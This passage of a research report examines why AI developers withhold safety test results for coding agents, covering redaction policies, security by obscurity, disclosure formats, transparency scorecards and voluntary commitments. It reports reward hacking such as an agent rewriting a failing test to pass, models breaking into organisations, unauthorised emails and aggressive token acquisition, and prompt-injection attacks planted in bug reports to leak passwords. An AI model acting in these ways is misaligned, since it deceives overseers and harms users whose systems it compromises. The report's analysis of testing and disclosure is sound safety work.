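The models show how withholding results can benefit developers, but not which drawbacks of publishing developers have in mind. Anthropic states some of its reasons in its rules for what it removes from its risk reports.

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit didn't justify. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview dropped the word "directly", so the rule now also covers text that would increase that risk only indirectly, though the change may have been ordinary editing.

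The rules in force for the August 2026 Risk Report are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. They list four grounds:

- **Legal compliance**, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- **Intellectual property**, including technical details of models, training methods and "other confidential business information".
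- **Public safety**, when someone could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy** of individuals.

The list is open-ended, because under the policy the reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. For example, the February 2026 Risk Report lists an appendix titled "[Appendix redacted]".

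Even when a report shows where material was removed, readers can't tell how important that material was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report redacts one incident in full. Anthropic also published a review of the report by its model Claude, which concluded that the company could have included a more abstract account of the incident.

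Outsiders can check redactions only if Anthropic shows them the missing text. Anthropic gave METR all the text redacted from the pilot report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR also read five passages missing from the public version of the February report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

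Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model above a high threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The reviewer would then see nearly everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. As an internal check, Anthropic promises to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees.

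These rules cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system, and apply to text in reports that Anthropic has decided to publish. They don't explain why a company would publish no prompt injection results for a coding tool. Most of the reasons given for withholding such results are inferences by outsiders.

The table lists the main possible reasons. "Details" means material such as the exact attacks, the logs and the design of safeguards. "Failure rate" means an overall result with the test conditions, such as 14 leaks in 1,000 runs with network access on. The last two columns are judgements, which the rest of the section explains.

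| Reason | Basis | Justifies withholding details? | Justifies withholding the failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Stated by Anthropic | Yes | At most until a fix is out |
| Trade secrets | Stated by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Legal duties of secrecy | Stated by Anthropic | Where they apply | Rarely |
| Fear of lawsuits | Inferred | No | No |
| Competition and headlines | Inferred | No | No |
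| Cost and pace of releases | Partly stated by Anthropic | Sometimes | No, if the developer already has it |
| Divided responsibility | Inferred | No | No |
| Buyers who ask privately or not at all | Inferred | No | No |
| No agreed test | Stated by benchmark makers, inferred for developers | Unreliable breakdowns | No, if the limits are stated |
| No test made | Inferred | Nothing to withhold | Nothing to withhold |

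### Help to attackers

If a developer publishes the exact text that made its agent leak a password, anyone can paste that text into a bug report to try the same attack. This is the best argument for secrecy, and it is hard to object to while the weakness remains unfixed.

Developers can publish test results without publishing the attacks that produced them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models, not agents, with known jailbreaks. It reports that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. It also gives each model's overall grade, the broad categories of attack and the error rate of its automated judge. It withholds the attack prompts, templates and code, but keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

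They say they are withholding the attacks because criminals could use them and because developers could train their models on them, which could raise test scores without making the models safer.

Even an overall result can help an attacker a little, because it shows which product to target. Maple and colleagues take this risk more seriously when an attack works on many systems, or when nobody can repair the weakness centrally, as with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If a coding tool has a repairable flaw, its developer could reasonably hold back the result until the fix is out. But retraining usually makes prompt injection rarer without eliminating it, so a developer that waited for a complete fix might never publish, and programmers would have to choose permission settings without knowing the risk.

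#### The dispute over secrecy as protection

Computer security researchers have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI companies have. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Researchers call relying on a secret design "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism.

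*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this history to AI. It accepts that secrecy can help. If two systems have equally good defences, the one whose design is unknown may be harder to attack, because the attacker first has to figure out how it works.

Critics object to relying on secrecy because the weakness exists whether or not anyone has published it. An attacker can find it independently, while the developer may feel safe and put off the repair. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from suggesting fixes and the makers of similar products from learning from the mistake. Wiz's GhostApproval report, for example, found the same weakness in six coding tools. A public report from any one of the six developers would have shown the other five where to look.

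Openness doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the problems found. They also describe private reporting followed by a public account as accepted good practice, and don't call for publishing everything immediately.

The case against obscurity is fairly strong for coding tools, because attackers can buy them. Someone who wants to plant an instruction in the O'Brien bug report can subscribe to the same agent, test hundreds of versions privately and post the one that works best. Hiding the failure rate does little to stop this person, but it does keep the number from the programmer, who is unlikely to run hundreds of attacks on her own tool.

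But the comparison with ordinary software is limited, because an attack on an AI model can stay useful long after publication. Publishing a software flaw after it is fixed is fairly safe for customers who update, whereas planted text that works against one model may also work against the next version or a competitor's model. This supports keeping the wording of successful attacks private for longer than the usual 90 days, while publishing how often they succeeded.

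### Trade secrets

Publishing can help competitors, which is the cost Verrecchia describes. A competitor could read in OpenAI's system card how the company trained Codex models to preserve users' edits, and copy the idea. A detailed account of how a classifier decides which commands to block would be even more useful, both to competitors and to anyone trying to get past the classifier.

A failure rate shows competitors how well a safeguard works, but not how to build one. For auto mode, Anthropic published both the classifier's 17% miss rate and its two-stage design, and evidently judged the competitive disadvantage acceptable.

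A developer could interpret "confidential business information" broadly enough to withhold any result that would hurt sales. In Anthropic's earlier reports, the rule included a test that balanced commercial sensitivity against the public benefit. In the current policy, that test is among the questions for the outside reviewer, and many reports won't have an outside reviewer.

### Legal duties and fear of lawsuits

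Export controls or a contract may prevent a developer from publishing some information. Anthropic's policy mentions both. These restrictions would usually cover particular facts, such as a customer's identity, which a developer can often leave out while still reporting the overall result.

Developers may also withhold results because they fear being sued. Anthropic's policy doesn't list this fear, and a company would have little reason to advertise it. Suppose a developer publishes that its agent leaked a password in 1.4% of test runs, and a customer later loses its passwords. The customer's lawyers can then use the published result to show that the developer knew about the danger and sold the product anyway.

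Anthropic's experience after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations shows that the worry has some basis. In a letter dated 10 August 2026, Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company had not released the logs and asked about potential negligence (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. Several concerned details in the disclosure, including which models and which period the 141,006 reviewed runs covered. Anthropic prompted these questions by publishing the number of runs, and a company that had never searched its records would not have received such a letter.

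But these are questions from Congress, not a lawsuit, and they followed real break-ins, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a company that published an ordinary test result.

Withholding test results also gives a developer only limited protection from lawsuits, because a court may be able to order it to hand over the records. A developer that knew about a danger and told nobody could then look worse than one that had warned its customers. A company worried only about lawsuits may be safest with no test records at all, so fear of lawsuits may discourage testing as much as publishing.

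### Competition and headlines

A developer that publishes a bad result gives journalists and competitors a number to quote, and they have no such number for developers that publish nothing. If Cursor reported that 5% of prompt injection attacks on its tool succeeded, and no other tool had a comparable figure, customers might conclude that Cursor was more dangerous than the others.

Much of the coverage of Anthropic's August report fits this pattern. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Journalists naturally focused on the increase, as in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web chose the biological weapons filters for its headline, a lapse that Anthropic had described in its own report. An AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor,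 OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), even classed the news as an incident or hazard. (The OECD notes that such entries don't represent its official views.)

The February report on Opus 4.6 had a similar reception. NDTV's headline was about risky behaviours in tests, and its article quoted Anthropic on unauthorised emails and the aggressive acquisition of login tokens. It also gave the company's overall assessment that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

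None of this shows that Anthropic lost customers, and some readers reacted the other way. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but now says he is grateful for them, because Anthropic revealed much that it didn't have to. The August report slightly improved his view of the company, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Buyers in the unravelling argument behave in roughly this way, but such a response depends on readers being willing to work through 186 pages.

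*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies that make AI models and found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. It suggests a weaker version of this motive: large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

That is plausible, but a middle rank can have other causes, such as similar legal departments or similar products. Wan and colleagues also conclude from the wide gaps between companies that transparency depends mostly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide pressures. Both claims can be true, but the second suggests that a developer's management has more freedom to publish than the incentives alone would suggest.

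A developer can reduce the damage from an unfair comparison by publishing the test conditions and its earlier results alongside the new ones. Fear of bad coverage is a good explanation for withholding results, but it can't justify doing so, because the coverage hurts a developer only to the extent that customers care about the result.

### Cost and the pace of releases

A careful safety report takes staff time, and small companies have less to spare. Coding tools also change fast, so an evaluation that takes two weeks may describe a version that customers no longer use.

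Anthropic's later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents describes one effect of time pressure. The company relied on AI agents to search the records because there were so many and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, so the July count of three was too low. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

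This is evidence that fast disclosure can be inaccurate, but not that the company should have waited. Customers and the affected organisations learned about three incidents in July and could read the correction later.

Rapid product change is a weaker reason to withhold safety results than it seems, because the same companies keep publishing capability scores. Cursor publishes its CursorBench results even though they go out of date as fast as prompt-injection results would. A tool developer could also publish injection results on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, with the version and date. Anthropic's policy similarly calls for a risk report every three to six months instead of one with each model, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable or riskier.

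The effort of reporting can justify a short report, but it is a weak reason to withhold the result. Once a developer has run the test, adding a paragraph with the result and conditions takes little work compared with the test.

### Responsibility divided between supplier and tool maker

When one company makes the model and another makes the coding tool, each has a reason to leave safety testing to the other. The model maker can point out that it doesn't control the tool's permissions, and the tool maker that it can't retrain the model. Both are often right, but the finished product may go untested as a result.

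Developers may publish no safety results because they rely on the model supplier's card. This is an inference from how often companies refer readers to those cards, and no developer discussed here has given it as a reason. It fits Cursor's report on Composer 2 poorly, because Cursor did further training on that model itself and still published no safety results.

Contracts could also keep results from being published. Anthropic's policy lists obligations to third parties as a ground for redaction, and some software licences forbid publishing benchmark results. MLCommons would have let a provider decline publication if the model's licence forbade it, but none of the eight models had such a licence. Contracts between model suppliers and tool makers are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily check them for similar clauses.

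The tool maker should normally run the test, because only it has the finished tool with its default settings. GLM-5.3 had very different results in two scaffolds, so a supplier's test of the model alone isn't enough. A tool maker that depends on its supplier for a fix can still publish the failure rate and disclose that dependence.

### Buyers who ask privately or not at all

Unravelling depends on buyers who look for safety results and choose tools accordingly. If programmers choose a tool for its speed and price, a good result on a prompt-injection test wins no customers, and even a small publishing cost is enough for the developer to withhold it.

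Large customers do ask about safety tests, but they often get their answers under a confidentiality agreement, and even then they may see little. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), for example, tells customers which security tests took place and what they covered, but states that it contains no findings. That summary is for ordinary business software, not a coding tool.

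Evidence is mixed on whether companies that sell to businesses disclose more. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were consistently more transparent than those selling to consumers, but in the AI Agent Index, agents for businesses had the largest share of empty safety fields. The two studies cover different companies and questions, and much of the transparency scorecard covers topics such as training data and computing power. A company can do well on those topics without reporting how its agent handles a malicious document.

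Private answers also undermine some of the other excuses. A developer that can give a bank an injection rate has already run the test and written up the result, so neither the cost of testing nor the pace of releases can explain why it gives freelance programmers no results. It may still have to remove a supplier's secrets before publishing.

### No agreed test

A developer that tests its tool with difficult attacks can report a higher failure rate than one that uses easy attacks, even if its tool is safer. Differences in test difficulty are probably the main reason published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode vary so widely. Without a common test, a developer that publishes an honest result can look less safe than competitors that publish nothing.

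Maple and colleagues describe the same problem in jailbreak testing. Benchmarks use different definitions of harm, attacks and scoring methods, so their attack success rates are hard to compare. Three of the eight models in their own benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Those models may have been robust, but they may also have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused because the prompts looked like attacks.

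They published the results they trusted but are withholding each model's results for individual types of harm, because their automated judge still makes too many errors and they had only 24 starting prompts per type. They plan to publish these results once they can attach proper margins of error. One of the organisations involved had suggested withholding them until then, arguing that anyone who publishes such sensitive results has an obligation to be accurate.

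A tool developer could do the same. If it has tested only 20 planted bug reports, it has good reason not to publish separate rates for five kinds of attack, since each rate would be based on only about four reports. It can still publish the overall count and describe the test. If it used the same test for several versions, customers could see whether the tool was improving, even if they couldn't compare it with a competitor's.

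### No test made

The simplest reason a developer might not publish a result is that it doesn't have one. Developers are unlikely to say so, and outsiders usually can't confirm it. Anthropic's incidents are close to an example, because the company had no finding to withhold until it searched its records in July 2026.

GitHub writes that it red-teams its cloud agent but gives no results. In Dye's model, this statement should make buyers more suspicious, because they can infer that GitHub has results it hasn't published, whereas a developer that doesn't mention testing may have none. In practice, the statement probably reassures most buyers, as the experiment by Jin and colleagues would suggest.

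A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that if sellers must publish any test they run, they may run none, because a seller that hasn't tested has nothing it must reveal. If publication is voluntary and buyers are sceptical, the same seller has a reason to test, since buyers will assume that a silent seller has something to hide. Buyers of coding tools don't seem to be that sceptical. A developer required to publish its tests but not to run any could therefore avoid the duty by not testing.

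## Reporting formats and public scorecards

There is no agreed safety test for coding tools, but since 2019 researchers and companies have produced at least six formats for reporting safety tests. Several groups also publish scorecards that compare companies. Most of these formats and scorecards cover models or whole companies, so they only partly fit coding agents.

### From model cards to STREAM

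The oldest of the six is the model card, from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019). A model card is meant to state what a model is for, which data its makers used to train and test it, and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that similar cards now appear on platforms such as Hugging Face. Google and SpaceXAI publish model cards too. The format suits a program that does one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, but it has no field for a coding agent's sandbox, approval settings or tools.

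OpenAI and Anthropic write system cards, which are much longer and also describe safeguards. Because a system card has no fixed list of questions, a developer can add a test when a new risk appears, but it can also drop one without making the omission obvious, as OpenAI did with prompt injection in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The agent card from the first AI Agent Index is a better fit because it covers guardrails and connections to other software as well as tests, but the Index's researchers filled in the cards, not the developers. The name can also be confusing, because the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for connecting agents to each other, uses "agent card" for a file that lists an agent's skills and address so that other software can connect to it. That file contains no safety results.

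The three newest formats describe a test instead of a product. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting who the testers were, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. These items apply to a coding agent without changes. METR's report on its work at OpenAI covered most of them, though it did not use the card format.

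*EvalCards* (Dhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary of a model's test results for both practitioners and researchers. For a coding agent, the summary would also need to include the scaffold version and permission settings.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It calls for reports to explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people perform on the same task. The same criteria also suit tests of coding tools, though most coding risks don't involve these weapons. For example, a report on Claude Code's auto mode is more informative because Anthropic also measured how many dangerous commands people let through.

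All three are voluntary proposals by researchers. Any developer of a coding tool could use them, but their publication is not evidence that any developer has done so.

### A card for an invented coding agent

A useful card for a coding agent can fit on one page. The example below builds on the invented test described earlier, in which a tool leaked a dummy password in 14 of 1,000 runs. The last column shows answers that would fill the same fields but give a programmer almost no information.

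| Field | Useful entry | Entry that says little |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2 of the tool, with the model's name and version; tested 4 to 8 May | "Latest version" |
| Settings | Network access on, approvals at their defaults | "Enterprise-grade safeguards" |
| Attack | Instructions planted in 100 bug reports, ten runs each; attackers could rewrite each text up to five times beforehand | "Extensive red-teaming" |
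| What counts as a failure | The dummy password reaches the attackers' server | "Unsafe behaviour" |
| Result | 14 of 1,000 runs; two of the bug reports caused 12 of the 14 leaks | "Over 98% secure" |
| Ordinary work | The agent fixed the reported bug in 870 of the 1,000 runs | "High accuracy" |
| Previous version | Version 3.1 leaked the password in 31 of 1,000 runs of the same test | "Continuously improving" |
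| Testers | The developer's own security team, with no outside check | "Leading experts" |
| Not tested | Insecure code, destructive actions, requests from criminals | (blank) |

The tool leaked nothing in 98.6% of runs, so "over 98% secure" is accurate, but that average understates the danger from an attacker who can try out texts in advance. The two most successful bug reports caused leaks in 12 of their 20 runs (60%), and such an attacker will use those two rather than the other 98.

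The breakdown also affects how to read the drop of 17 leaks from version 3.1. If one attack text that had worked in all ten runs stopped working, it would account for 10 of the 17, and the tool might be hardly any safer against new attacks.

The row on ordinary work shows that the agent didn't avoid leaks just by failing early, and the final row lists the kinds of failure the test didn't cover.

### When a form becomes marketing

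Vendors often give answers like those in the last column, at least when they sell AI systems to governments. Kuehnert and colleagues studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the form to help public agencies decide what to buy, and more than 300 public bodies use it. The systems in the study include chatbots for residents and software for reviewing building permits, so the findings are about AI products in general, not coding tools specifically.

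The team collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. The form asks for current performance, yet 21 FactSheets gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring it. Those vendors may have withheld their results, or they may never have measured performance.

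The vendors that gave numbers often left out what a reader needs to interpret them. None used a public dataset, and one reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Another answered the performance question with a 70% to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which may be useful to a buyer but doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors must also complete the form to join the coalition. The coalition's review mainly checks that they have answered the questions, not that the answers are accurate. A vendor therefore gains little by admitting a weakness and risks losing a sale to a competitor that writes something vague.

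A form is therefore likely to fill up with marketing when vendors also use it to advertise, any text counts as an answer, and reviewers check only that it is complete. Requiring a number and the test conditions would help, because a vendor would have to either supply them or visibly leave them out, but the vendor could still choose an easy test.

Kuehnert and colleagues are more positive about using the FactSheet to start a conversation. An official can ask what "human review" means in practice, and some vendors answer more openly once they trust the agency. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it didn't expect a trap. Follow-up questions work for a city with a procurement office, but a programmer who downloads a coding agent has nobody to ask and needs a card that is complete when published.

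The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leadership, which gave them good access but also some stake in the form's success, but they were still quite critical of the form. It was voluntary, and vendors that declined to fill it in may well disclose even less than the 39 that agreed.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

Companies do not choose the questions on a scorecard. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2025 edition is by Wan and colleagues, scores each company on 100 questions about its flagship foundation model (a large model on which other products are built). A company gets one point for each question on which it has published enough information. Thirty-four questions concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks, and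 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

The team scored 13 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven prepared their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. The agent found more information than people had on an average of 13 questions per company and less on 8, but people still had to discard irrelevant results.

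Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add information, which raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The table shows how many companies earned the point for questions about testing.

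| What the company published | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Names of outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests made before release | 4 |
| Results of tests of its safeguards | 3 |
| Capability tests that outsiders can reproduce | 2 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can reproduce | 1 |
| Safeguard tests that outsiders can reproduce | 0 |

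Four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Only IBM's risk evaluation was reproducible, which under the Index's rules means that the company published the code and prompts. This is a demanding standard for safety tests, because a developer that keeps successful attacks secret until it has fixed the weakness can't earn the point, even if it has good reasons.

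The fall of 17 points overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the team made some of the old ones stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also includes four companies scored for the first time, which got 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

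Some reporting got worse, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

The 2025 edition still appears to be the newest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published on 13 October, presents it as current.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades for both safety and transparency. In the July 2026 edition, no company got more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, and called this "moving the goalposts".

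A scorecard that tracks promises can show when a company replaces a strict policy with a looser one. A count of documents would miss the change because the company still has a published policy, and the company might keep its point in a transparency index. But a letter grade depends heavily on the graders' judgement about which promises matter, and it combines many topics, so a programmer can't learn from a company's overall C+ whether its coding agent deletes files.

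### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan has launched a scorecard, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, based on tests instead of documents. iAfrica, drawing on a report by TechCrunch, describes it as 17 benchmarks of how models behave as autonomous agents, including tests for prompt injection and reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it gets a good score without doing the task properly. For example, an agent asked to fix a crash might rewrite the failing test so that it always passes.

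Across 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. (A rate of 0.8% is less than one scenario in 25, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios several times or given partial scores.) With so few scenarios, a different selection could reorder models with similar rates, but it would be very unlikely to close a gap of 50 points.

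Google's newer models resisted prompt injection much better. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of all, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, those rates would be about 0.16% and 17% per attempt. The 5.83% that Trajectory Labs measured for Codex was a rate per attempt, so it isn't directly comparable with the tracker's 15-attack rates.

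#### Gray Swan's commercial ties

Gray Swan tests its own customers' products. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and reports a $40 million funding round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance as customers.

The company's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) indicates that he is one of two foundation directors who aren't on the for-profit company's board. He is therefore less likely to have a personal financial interest in OpenAI's sales, but he still helps govern an organisation whose model came first in one of his company's tests.

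AI companies and government testers also write research together. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public prompt injection competition. Seventeen of them work for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, and others work for the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The published results don't suggest that it favours its customers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers, had the seven best results for reward hacking, but two other customers, xAI and Google DeepMind, each had a model that cheated in more than half of cases. Nvidia is developing 12 new benchmarks with Gray Swan, yet one of its models had the worst result for prompt injection.

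A subtler problem is that developers could tune their models to Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers scores that compare different versions of a model, including against competitors. A developer that buys this service could adjust its model until it resists Gray Swan's style of attack, and then do well on the tracker without being equally robust against other styles. There is no evidence that this has happened. A good way to check would be to use a set of attacks that Gray Swan keeps from all its customers, like the one Apollo Research kept from Anthropic.

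### Do scores change what companies do?

The best evidence that scoring companies leads them to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the first to ask companies for reports. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58. The effect continued on a smaller scale in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and credited the Index with prompting some of those disclosures. An earlier study had found nothing public on this from 11 of 16 companies, though the two groups of companies differed.

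This effect depends on companies taking part, and fewer now do. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% (7 of 23) in 2025. The team contacted more companies in 2025, which explains part of the drop, but the number of reports also halved. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses.

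Companies can also avoid a score by refusing to take part. The Index team compiled its own reports on Anthropic and five other companies that hadn't submitted one. But Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple also declined to take part and got no score, so the Index leaves out Microsoft, the company behind GitHub Copilot.

Among the companies that received a score, those that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. This could mean that taking part makes companies more open, or that open companies are more willing to take part. Wan and colleagues say the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the process.

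The AI Safety Index gives less reason for optimism, since four companies weakened their commitments even though the institute was grading them. They might have weakened those commitments further without the grades, but one edition isn't enough to tell.

Critics object that such indexes reward paperwork, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is open to this criticism. It gives one point for publishing the results of a risk evaluation and another for making the evaluation reproducible. It also gives one point each for publishing terms of use and a change log, which all 13 companies do. As Exame points out, the score measures disclosure, not model quality, so IBM's 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

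The Index sets out to measure disclosure, and outsiders can't criticise a test they have never seen, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. It becomes serious when buyers treat a transparency score as a safety score. The AI Agent Index avoids part of this problem by publishing its entries without a total score.

Tests such as Gray Swan's are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether developers will respond, and they could respond by training their models to pass the test.

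### Which instruments examine coding tools

| Instrument | What it examines | Where the evidence comes from | Coding tools as products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Products for public agencies | The vendor's answers | Only if a vendor submits one |
| AI Agent Index, 2025 | 30 agents | Public documents | Yes, three |
| AL-Maamari's privacy scorecard | Five assistants | Mainly company documents | Yes, but only their privacy |
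| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One model from each of 13 companies | Company reports and public documents | No |
| AI Safety Index | Companies | Evaluators' grades | No |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models acting as agents | Gray Swan's own tests | No, it lists results by model |

Gray Swan's tracker comes closest to a safety test of coding tools. The company's prompt injection benchmark includes coding agents, so some scenarios may closely resemble a programmer's work. But the tracker ranks models, so it can't capture differences between tools, and Feng and colleagues found a large one for GLM-5.3.

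The two scorecards that cover coding tools as products are not based on running the tools. To compare Cursor with Copilot, someone would have to install both with their default settings and attack them in the same way, as Trajectory Labs did with Claude Code and Codex. They would then have to repeat the test as new versions came out.

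## Which commitments and laws require publication

Scorecards can embarrass developers into publishing test results but can't force them to. Governments have sought publication first through promises from AI companies and later through laws. Most of these promises and laws concern the most powerful models and the risk of catastrophe, so a company can comply with all of them without publishing any test of its coding tool.

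### What companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

One of the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House was to publish reports on new models. As quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), these reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", as far as it is responsible to disclose them, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

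This promise to publish results applies only to some models. The July version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version covered a new coding tool built on an existing model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised "public transparency" about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by stating that none do. The main result was safety frameworks, which describe how a company intends to manage catastrophic risks and which tests it plans to run, but not the results of those tests.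 Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

The American government's more recent arrangements make even less public. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government had not published its framework for these reviews by 9 September, when a group of advocates urged it to do so in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

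Later that month, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator is to "carry out independent assessments" of whether the controls work, and the committee receives the reports. None of the layers includes publication. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also sets no common testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests.

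The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on independent checking but weaker on publication. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q Developer, have not signed it.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

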